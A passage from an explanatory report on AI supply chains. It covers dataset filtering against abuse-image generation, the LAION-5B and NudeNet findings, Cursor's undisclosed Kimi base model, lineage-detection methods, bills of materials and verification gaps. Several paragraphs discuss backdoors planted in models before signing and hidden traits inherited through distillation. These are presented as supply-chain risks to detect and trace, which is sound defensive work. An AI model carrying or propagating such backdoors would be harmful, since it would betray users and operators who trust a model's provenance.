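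A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the recommendation of several child-safety organisations to keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, so that the model lacks one of the two concepts it would have to combine. They used children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in and tested whether a model trained without pictures of children could still generate such images.

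They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding the pictures to remove. The best found 93.9% of the images with children, but also wrongly flagged 35% of those without. Applied to a dataset of about 2.3 million images, it would leave this many pictures of children behind:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

To estimate how many images of children remain after filtering, multiply the number of images by the share that show people, the share of those that show a child, and the share of those that the filter misses. In a dataset of billions, millions would remain.

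Creţu and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and had people judge the images. They measured protection by the number of attempts a user would need. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *r* = 0.5, a user needs 5 attempts to reach a 95% chance of success. Halving *r* to 0.25 raises this to only 11. A filter therefore has to make success extremely rare to stop a persistent user. This one did not, since at most 12 attempts with the filtered models were enough for a high chance of success. The filter did have some effect, since the children in the images looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models.

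Further training on pictures of children removed most of that protection. To test whether a perfect filter would hold up better, the team chose a cartoon character invented after an existing model was trained, so the model could not have seen it. The model never produced the character from prompts alone, but it could after fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers, and none to open-weight models.

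Filtering also had side effects. Women in images of mothers looked older, and one model had more trouble drawing playgrounds. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and glasses may be a poor substitute for the real concept. The team also tested the filter alone, while a company would normally combine it with checks on prompts and outputs. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Koltermann (2026) quotes Creţu, who says filtering makes such images harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

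This suggests that the abuse images in LAION-5B were not necessary for the ability. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content can probably combine the two concepts without having seen an abuse image, and deleting 2,236 links would remove neither concept. The images may still have made the results worse or closer to real victims, but no experiment has measured this. Possessing and copying the images harms the people they show, which is reason to remove them whatever a model learns from them.

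Researchers are also looking for ways to examine a model without generating anything. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes tests on a model's parameters and internal computations to detect whether somebody fine-tuned it on abuse images, but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

### NudeNet: inheriting a problem without holding the data

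NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult sites. Developers use it to train and test software that detects nudity, a more benign purpose than generating images. A classifier trained on it is available separately. The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019.

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that NudeNet contained nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom authorities had identified or already knew about. The Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the total is probably an undercount, like the one for LAION-5B. Even so, these images make up about one in a thousand of those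 in NudeNet, compared with one in 1.8 million for the suspected items in LAION-5B.

C3P also searched the academic literature and found more than 250 works that cited NudeNet, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and more than twice as many, 29, had relied on the classifier or model. C3P does not describe the 50 as a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

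The 13 projects may have had illegal images on their computers and could delete them. The 29 projects had only a file of the classifier's parameters, which they could not search for images. Deleting every copy of the dataset would not change that file. To remove their connection to the dataset, somebody would have to train a new classifier on clean data, and each project would have to switch to it.

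It is less clear what practical fault the 29 inherited. No published test compares the classifier with one trained without the 680 images, and removing a thousandth of the data might barely affect its accuracy. Their only problem may be that they rely on a tool built partly from images of abuse. Some of them may not know this, because C3P sent its removal notice to Academic Torrents and not to people who had downloaded the classifier.

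### Who acted, and who paid

Mark Russo, an independent developer, brought NudeNet to C3P's attention. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he was building an app to detect nudity and unpacked the dataset in his Google Drive to test it. Google's automated checks found abuse images, and on 31 July 2025 he lost access to the email account he had used for 14 years and the services that ran his apps. He explained where the files came from, but Google rejected two appeals. He reported the dataset to NCMEC and C3P, whose investigation led to its removal. Google restored his account only after 404 Media asked about it, and said that its review should have recognised the upload as non-malicious.

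| Party | What it did | Reported penalty over the abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | Published LAION-5B, then withdrew and cleaned it | None |
| Stability AI | Funded LAION-5B and trained models on part of it | None |
| Runway | Released Stable Diffusion 1.5 and removed it in 2024 | None |
| Hugging Face | Hosted the dataset's links and the model | None |
| Academic Torrents | Hosted NudeNet and removed the images after C3P's notice | None |
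| Mark Russo | Uploaded NudeNet for testing and reported it | Months without his Google accounts |

Russo's penalty came from a company's rules, not from a court. LAION and Stability AI have faced lawsuits, but over copyright.

Each organisation could point to another as responsible. LAION said in its re-release notice that it distributes only links and is not responsible for the content behind them. Stability AI told 404 Media that Runway had released version 1.5, and that its own models had used a filtered subset of LAION-5B. Hugging Face said that users are responsible for what they upload. Unsettled law made this problem of many hands worse. In 2023 there was no precedent on who is responsible when a scraping tool collects illegal images, and it was unclear whether a list of links counts as illegal material. Thiel told Hendrix that laws on possession usually concern something more intentional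 than a thousand images among almost six billion.

The same laws discourage people from checking for such images. 404 Media reports that viewing or searching for them can be a crime in the United States, even for researchers. Canada's law has exceptions for research, and the Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with British prosecutors. A local police force gave two Purdue University researchers law-enforcement status, and they do this work in a secure police facility. Developers who test their own models face a similar risk. *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a Stanford proposal that Congress let companies test rigorously without fear of prosecution.

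Large companies can now screen data before training, as Thiel had recommended, but this does not always help to trace the images' source. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Amazon sent most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025. Amazon had removed the images before training, but its reports contained almost no information about where the images came from. NCMEC called the reports "inactionable" because it could not use them to get the originals taken down or help the police find offenders. Other companies sent far fewer reports, but with more detail.

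In a letter to the US Senate in April 2026, Amazon said that it had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that human reviewers had found 99.6% of them to be false positives. It withdrew the mistaken reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses it still had for the 4,376 confirmed items.

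## Products built on an undisclosed base model

Researchers could trace LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the model's developers had disclosed what data they trained it on. Other firms sell products without naming the model they are built on. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

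VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that records the messages between an application and its servers, and found the model's identifier in one message. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Both accounts may be true, but only VentureBeat describes a method. If VentureBeat is right, Fynn relied on a label that Cursor could easily have changed.

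Both firms confirmed the connection. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the announcement. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, a company that hosts models, under an "authorized commercial partnership". The criticism therefore concerned what Cursor had told its customers, since Moonshot did not accuse it of taking the model without permission. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, has the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

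Leaving the base model undisclosed can make faults harder to trace. If researchers found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a customer who didn't know that Composer 2 was built on it would have no reason to check Composer 2.

A developer can also make false claims about a model whose parameters are public. In September 2024, a model called Reflection-70B was promoted as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, until volunteers compared parameters and found that they did not support the claims. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe this case and a longer dispute from July 2025, in which an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. The group had measured how the spread of certain parameters changes from layer to layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis went offline. People argued about the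 0.927 figure for days before anyone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

Such disputes are likely to recur, because Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and relies on makers to declare parent models voluntarily. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier study, the Model Atlas, which found that more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent, and many makers probably left the field empty without meaning to hide anything, so the figure does not measure concealment.

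### Comparing parameters

An investigator who can download both models can compare their parameters directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, whereas models trained from scratch by different developers end up with unrelated values even if they have the same design.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares models using a sample of their parameters. For each large table of parameters, it computes 32 positions from the table's role, layer and size, and reads a block of 16,384 numbers at each, so it samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. For a medium-sized model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. It then computes, among other measures, the cosine similarity of the two samples, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original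 and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines four measures into a probability and names a parent only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports a suggestive but inconclusive match. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious settings because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed case. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 test models with well-documented parents. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90, and the highest scored 0.66, but this result is still statistically compatible with a true false-match rate of almost 3%.

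A merged model has several parents, and modelDNA can also estimate their proportions. Let **y** be the sample from the merged model and **x**<sub>1</sub>, **x**<sub>2</sub>, … the samples from its suspected parents. Most merging methods average parameters, at least approximately, so

**y** ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>**x**<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>**x**<sub>2</sub> + …

where the proportions *a* add up to 1. Solving this directly gives poor results. The parents usually come from one base model and are nearly identical, so very different proportions fit almost equally well. Because the proportions add up to 1, the tool can subtract the base model's sample, **x**<sub>0</sub>, from everything:

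**y** − **x**<sub>0</sub> ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>(**x**<sub>1</sub> − **x**<sub>0</sub>) + *a*<sub>2</sub>(**x**<sub>2</sub> − **x**<sub>0</sub>) + …

Each bracket now contains only the changes from one parent's fine-tuning. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to change the parameters in very different directions, which makes the proportions easy to tell apart.

The creator of Monarch-7B reported merging three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because adding a second parent always improves the fit a little, even for a model that is not a merge, and the improvement here was too small to show that Monarch-7B was a merge. The method also needs a list of candidates that includes the true parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent.

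Comparing parameters fails in some common situations. The tool can compare only models with the same number of layers, so it found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It also cannot detect distillation. A determined developer can rearrange a model's parameters without changing its behaviour, which defeats three of the four measures.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a firm that tries to take credit for a successful model by falsely presenting a close relative, such as the model's grandparent, as its parent. They propose that a trusted authority obtain both models' parameters, through the courts if necessary, and check whether the knowledge retained in the child model and the knowledge altered by fine-tuning add up to the claimed parent's knowledge. Under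 their theorem, this is a necessary condition for parentage, so a model that fails the check is not the parent, but passing does not prove that it is.

### Comparing outputs

Customers use Composer 2 through Cursor's own product, so an outsider has only its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. They give two models the same unfinished sentences and compute

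μ = (sentences that both models continue with the same word) / (all sentences)

They choose sentences with no obvious next word, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be".

A high μ alone is weak evidence of ancestry, because unrelated models also agree often. The test therefore includes control models, which perform similar tasks but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect model. The suspected parent must agree with the suspect model significantly more often than every control does.

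Suppose that a suspect model agrees with the alleged parent on 52% of 1,000 sentences, and with the closest control on 43%. A standard test for comparing two proportions divides the difference by its expected random variation:

*z* = (0.52 − 0.43) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1,000) ≈ 4.0

If the two true rates were equal, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. With 100 sentences, *z* would be about 1.3, and the same gap would occur about one time in ten.

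In two collections totaling over 600 models, the test identified 80–90% of the true parents, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. Using more sentences reduces random error but doesn't correct for badly chosen controls. For example, two independently trained medical models may agree because they both learned medical language. If the controls were general-purpose models, the test could falsely indicate descent.

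The test is also sensitive to how the investigator formats the prompts. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, repeated the test on 56 other models and measured its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. The AUROC was 0.988 when every model received plain text. It fell to 0.556, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when each model received text in its recommended format, which for a chatbot includes markers around the user's message. An outsider testing a commercial product often can't control this format.

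Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions. From 3,000 exam questions, it selects 40 that the alleged parent confidently gets wrong, giving the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. It also favors wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, just as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same unusual error. In one example, a true descendant matched the parent's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched 10.

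Stemma scored 0.967 with the recommended formats. At a threshold where 1% of unrelated pairs test positive, it detected 87.8% of related pairs. The benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, so the 1% threshold depends on only six or seven of them. The method needs the alleged parent's probabilities for each option, which Moonshot or any user of Kimi's published parameters could obtain. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

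A model can have several ancestors, but both methods test one alleged parent at a time or pick a single candidate. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidates and test whether any is unusually close to the suspect model. If so, they move the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until no remaining candidate is unusually close. They prove that, given enough sentences, the list will contain every true ancestor in the pool with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average.

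This guarantee protects against missing an ancestor, but not against naming a model that isn't one. The lists average 2.1 names, of which at most two can be true ancestors, so ten searches produce at least one wrong name on average. That error rate is acceptable for a company checking which of its products might have a known flaw, but not for a lawsuit.

None of these three studies tested models with more than 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion. Cursor also trained Kimi heavily to make Composer 2, which could weaken the resemblance between the two models. So it is unclear whether any of the tests would have identified the base model if Fynn had not found the label.

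### Identifying the family of an image generator

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LineagePrint, a method for investigators who have some images but no access to the model that produced them. A pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and LineagePrint keeps the combinations of those numbers that best separate a set of known generators. It then averages these combinations over several images from the same source, which removes much of the variation due to what the images show. An investigator can compare the resulting fingerprint with those of the known generators.

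LineagePrint distinguished unknown generators from known ones with an AUROC of 0.89 when given sets of eight images, but only 0.63 when given single images. AUROC measures how well the method's scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, not the percentage of sets classified correctly. At a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5%, the method flagged 66% of the sets from unknown generators.

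Chen and colleagues separately used sets of 16 images to identify a model's base model. Lightly modified descendants and merges matched their base model in 551 of 576 sets, but models fine-tuned heavily towards a style such as anime or photorealism matched it in only 1 of 360. Many people who adapt Stable Diffusion want a particular style, so the method may fail on the descendants that most interest an investigator.

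The fingerprint partly reflects components that a developer can replace. One is the decoder, which turns the model's internal result into an image. When Chen and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5's decoder with the one from version 2.1, all 24 sets matched version 2.1. Editing or uploading images can also change the fingerprint. This raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 35% when thresholds were set on unprocessed images.

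### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

A distilled model shares no parameters with its teacher that would reveal the link, but it may pick up the teacher's habits of phrasing. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, so they have a commercial reason to look for these habits in other models. The teacher's identity also matters for tracing faults, because a distilled model can acquire hidden traits from its teacher through subliminal learning.

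*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SCOUT to look for such habits. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the model checks the answer" becomes article, noun, verb, article, noun. It then counts sequences of three to five labels in the answers of the student and each candidate teacher, ignoring sequences that all the candidates use about equally.

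Some candidates write in a common style that resembles everyone's. SCOUT therefore compares the student's distance from a candidate *T* with the other candidates' distances from *T*:

*Z* = (student's average distance from *T* − other candidates' average distance from *T*) / (spread of the other candidates' distances)

The candidate with the lowest *Z* is the most likely teacher. If the runner-up is almost as close, SCOUT can decline to name anyone.

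Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The students had been trained on R1's answers. Other groups then trained them further to make the twelve descendants, ten of which received no more training on R1's answers. With each of four sets of questions, SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher behind all twelve. It also correctly found that the models the two students were built from were not students of R1. A rival method that also used those earlier models did equally well on mathematics questions, but identified at most four of the twelve from ordinary conversation.

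The twelve results are less independent than they look because they involve only one teacher and two students. SCOUT also had to name a candidate in this test, and the true teacher was always among the options. In a separate test that allowed it to abstain, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the team removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT named none of the others.

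Accuracy fell sharply when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher, such as successive versions of one model. Further fine-tuning could also erase the evidence. Jang and colleagues stress that failing to detect distillation doesn't show that none took place.

### False accusations in a large search

A test that works well on one suspect model can produce many false accusations when somebody runs it on every model on a website. Suppose a company checks 1,020 models, of which 20 descend from its own and 1,000 do not. Its test has Stemma's measured accuracy, finding 87.8% of descendants and wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated models. The company would correctly identify about 18 descendants and wrongly accuse about 10 other developers, so more than a third of its accusations would be false.

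The usual remedy is a correction for multiple tests. The simplest version, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. If the company accepts a 5% risk of making any false accusation, each test may have an error rate of only 0.05/1,020, or about 0.005%. The company must then demand much higher scores, which some true descendants will not reach:

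| Error rate per unrelated model | Expected false accusations | Descendants found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 13 |
| 0.005% | 0.05 | 7 |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that the scores of related and unrelated models follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real scores. Under this assumption, avoiding the ten false accusations increases the number of missed descendants from 2 to 13.

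Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's because it relaxes the requirement after each successful comparison. In a search this large, the first few requirements would be almost identical to Bonferroni's. Their correction covers the comparisons for one suspect model, so a company that tests 1,020 suspects would need a further correction across them.

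A correction is reliable only if the test's error rate has been measured properly. Confirming an error rate of 1 in 20,000 would take tens of thousands of unrelated model pairs, and the Stemma benchmark has 672. The calculation also treats all errors as random. If 30 of the unrelated models resemble the company's model because they learned from the same public data, a stricter threshold may still flag them as related.

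A company can reduce the trade-off by using the lenient test only as a screen. The test would flag 28 models, few enough to examine individually by comparing parameters, where these are public, or by asking the developers for training records. Qiu and colleagues recommend using their method this way, followed by expert checks.

### Why descent does not show the cause

Even a certain match would only show which model a developer started from, and the developer may have changed that model considerably since. To build Composer 2, Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). During reinforcement learning, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or to use only the command-line terminal. Cursor says it added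 rewards to correct such behaviour when it appeared.

Suppose a customer of Composer 2 found rambling comments in their code and then learned that the product was built on Kimi. They might blame Moonshot, Kimi's developer, although Cursor first observed the behaviour during its own training. But that timing doesn't rule out Kimi as a contributing cause, because another base model might have responded differently to the same rewards.

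Cursor's vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). The Decoder describes the same figure as a share of pre-training. Either way, the figure measures effort, so it can't be used to determine Moonshot's share of the blame for a fault.

Knowing that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 makes a useful first test possible. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can give it a task that Composer 2 failed. If Kimi fails in the same way, Composer 2 may have inherited the fault, or it may have learned the same mistake independently from Cursor's data. If Kimi succeeds, Cursor's training probably contributed to the fault, perhaps in combination with something in the base model. To separate these possibilities, Cursor would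 have to repeat its training on a different base model and see whether the fault returned, because no one else has the necessary data and training environment.

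## Records that travel with a model: datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

Cursor's customers learned which base model they were using only after an outsider found a label in the product's network traffic. With a written record supplied with the product, they could have looked it up. Since 2018, researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed several kinds of record. The earliest describe a single dataset or model. Later ones link components, make the links readable by software, or show who vouches for a file.

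### Describing one dataset or one model

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The creators of a dataset answer written questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

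One datasheet question covers errors, noise and redundancies. If Hospital C's clerks habitually record treatments that the doctor then drops, the hospital could disclose this in its answer, and Firm B could correct the records before fine-tuning. That works only if whoever fills in the datasheet knows about the habit. Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets by hand, because answering the questions should make creators reconsider their choices. They also say that a datasheet is not meant for tracking provenance or versions and does not prove what a dataset contains.

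Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages for models. It has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence
- intended use
- factors that may affect performance, such as users' age or the recording equipment
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results
- ethical considerations
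- caveats and recommendations

The main aim of a model card is to report results separately for different groups of people. A card for a speech recogniser might give one error rate for younger speakers and another for older ones. The version field also helps users match a known bug to the right release. However, Mitchell and colleagues concede in the template that training data details "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they do not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods. A developer can therefore fill in every section properly without naming any training dataset.

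### Linking the components

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) connected such descriptions in a public graph of datasets, models and applications. Each entry lists the other entries needed to build it, along with details such as the organisation, size and licence. In March 2023 the graph had 262 entries from 63 organisations, joined by 356 links. Readers can follow the links downstream as well as upstream, for example from The Pile, a large text collection, to the models that several institutions trained on it.

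The graph can contain only what somebody has disclosed or discovered. Its entries for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude listed no dependencies. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for datasets and models that must exist but are almost unknown to the public. They also worry about upkeep, since volunteers have to add each new product and developers may have little reason to help.

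An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's components. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX to AI. By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants. It considered 103 fields and kept 36, although the paper's counts for the two parts of the extension, 20 and 18, add up to 38. The AI part covers a model's identifiers, version, licence, architecture, training and known risks. The dataset part covers origin, suppliers, collection, preprocessing, intended use, biases and sensitive data. Only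 five AI fields and six dataset fields are required, because the group cared more about wide adoption than completeness.

SPDX's *RelationshipType* also defines standard names for the links between components, including "trainedOn", "testedOn", "dependsOn" and "descendantOf". But the AI profile's conformance rules, set out in SPDX's *AI*, require only two statements about each model's licence, so a developer can satisfy them without a "trainedOn" link to any dataset.

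OWASP CycloneDX can record much of the same information, and its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* has headings for technical limitations, performance trade-offs, fairness and environmental effects. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing security flaws.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum contents, grouped into seven clusters: the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The dataset cluster includes provenance and sensitivity, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes. The list distinguishes the author of a record from the producer of the component, which matters when Firm B has to write the entry for Firm A's model. It puts a model's lineage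 in a general description field, along with capabilities and limitations. If developers fill that field with prose, software will have trouble searching it for a faulty parent model.

### Showing who vouches for a file

Anyone can type a false entry into a bill of materials. A digital signature lets the recipient check that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool that signs a model by computing a hash of each of its files and signing the list of hashes.

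An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody made a file. In-toto, a framework for ordinary software, produces one for each step of a build, listing the step's input and output files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well such statements are protected. Its lowest build level requires only that a provenance record exist. Higher levels require a hosted build service to sign the record and protect the signing key from the developers who use the service.

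### A bill of materials for the medical app

Suppose that Firm A fine-tunes and runs the summarising model on its own servers, as Firm B's supplier. Firm B's bill of materials for the app might then contain these entries:

| Component | Supplier | Version | File hash | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit-notes app | Firm B | 3.1 | Recorded | contains S |
| Summarising model (S) | Firms A and B | 20 April 2026 | Unavailable | descendantOf M; trainedOn C and D |
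| Base model (M) | Firm A | February 2026 | Unavailable | trainedOn T |
| Pre-training text (T) | Firm A | Unknown | Unavailable | Unknown |
| Hospital C's records (C) | Hospital C | Export of 2 March 2026 | Recorded | Unknown |
| Hospital D's records (D) | Hospital D | Export of 9 March 2026 | Recorded | Unknown |

The bill identifies the exact hospital exports that were used, and the hashes let Firm B confirm years later that it is examining the same files. But for the pre-training text, the bill records only that such text exists. It also omits the link from T to C in the first section's example, where Hospital C copied sample dialogues from a public website.

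The bill of materials lists the base model version that Firm B approved at release. If Firm A has since moved the service to a newer base model without telling anyone, the bill is wrong and nothing in it shows the error. To find out which version was running when the doctor saw the patient, Firm B needs a log that Firm A's servers wrote at the time.

*Who else is affected if Hospital C's data is faulty?* Firm B's bill does not answer this, because its links lead upstream from one app. Somebody would have to search every other firm's bill for Hospital C's records. The hospital can list the firms it gave the records to, but probably not those firms' customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that even for security flaws, the G7 document calls a bill "not sufficient" by itself and recommends connecting it to security advisories and scanning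 tools.

The bill of materials cannot show what caused the note to record a thumb splint either, but it makes an investigation easier. It lists the components that Firm B can remove or replace in a test, and Firm B can use the hashes to confirm that it is testing the right export.

### Four gaps

Some of these limits would remain even if every firm kept careful records. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that existing tools for checking software rely on assumptions that trained models break. Conventional software is already a large part of the problem. They assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running an AI system, which drew in 11,508 further packages. The whole collection had about 392 million lines of code. They name four gaps that trained models add to this: verifiability, versioning, observability and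 traceability.

**Verifiability** means that an outsider can check whether a model is what its producer claims. With ordinary software, the outsider can often compile the same source code and compare hashes, and a difference is a sign of tampering. Training a model, however, rarely gives the same result twice. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 and then adding the result to 1,000 gives 1,001. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and these small differences build up over millions of training steps. If two training runs produce different hashes, the outsider therefore can't tell whether anyone tampered with either one.

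A model can have a valid signature and still contain a backdoor. Suppose an attacker breaks into Firm A's training cluster and plants a backdoor before the cluster signs the finished model. The signature correctly shows that the file came from Firm A's cluster and has not changed since it was signed. Something similar happened to ordinary software in early 2026, when attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that its signatures were valid because the legitimate build system had produced the release.

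They suggest dividing the process into steps. Preprocessing, file conversion and compression can usually give identical results each time, so outsiders can check them with hashes. For training, an outsider could check whether a second run produces a statistically similar model. The comparison would have to be very sensitive to catch a backdoor like the one in the road-sign detector, which hardly affected results on ordinary signs. Special hardware could also provide evidence of which program it ran, but Cesarano and Monperrus say this kind of verification does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

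**Versioning** lets an operator record a working combination of components and return to it later. Software developers do this with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package. AI components depend on one another in ways that a lockfile does not record. An add-on trained for one version of a base model may malfunction on the next, and a prompt may depend on the model always answering in a certain format. If Firm A changes its model, Firm B can restore its own old prompts and filters but not the model they were designed for. One study that Cesarano and Monperrus cite found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Some providers let customers request a dated version, which helps until the provider withdraws it.

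**Observability** means that an operator can notice a change in behaviour and connect it to the component that changed. Ordinary programs tend to crash or report an error when a component doesn't fit, but an AI system may keep producing plausible output. In the paper's example, a question-answering system gets worse over two weeks in which its operators rebuild the document index, tighten an output filter and edit the prompt. Its speed and error rate look normal, so nobody notices until complaints accumulate. Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling each answer with the versions of all the components behind it. Firm B could then identify which base model wrote the splint note and compare error rates between versions, although the effects of changes made on the same day would still be hard to separate.

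**Traceability** means being able to list and verify all of a component's ancestors and descendants. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent AI lineage, because they model predictable steps with a single parent. If a developer trains base model P on the answers of a teacher model, Q, a record with room for one parent would list only P. If researchers later found a harmful trait in Q, a search for Q's descendants would miss the student, even though subliminal learning might have passed the trait on. Similarly, a merged model's record would omit every parent after the first.

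The phrase "single parent" is a little too strong, since an in-toto statement can list several input files and an SPDX model can be "descendantOf" several others. But these links don't record the role of each parent. SPDX has no link type for fine-tuning, distillation or merging, so a model merged from P and Q in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 could have the same two "descendantOf" links as the student in the example. An investigator needs to know whether a model was merged or distilled, because comparing parameters can reveal the parents of a merged model but not the teacher of a distilled one.

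Cesarano and Monperrus would also record decisions. If Firm B trained five versions of its model and released the one that passed a safety threshold, a different threshold might have put another version into clinics, even with the same data. Someone also has to join the separate records. After Stanford's report on LAION-5B, no software could list the models trained on that dataset.

### How complete the records are

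Existing records often lack basic facts. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. It found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%. These errors can spread down the supply chain when developers copy a wrong licence from a hosting site into their own records.

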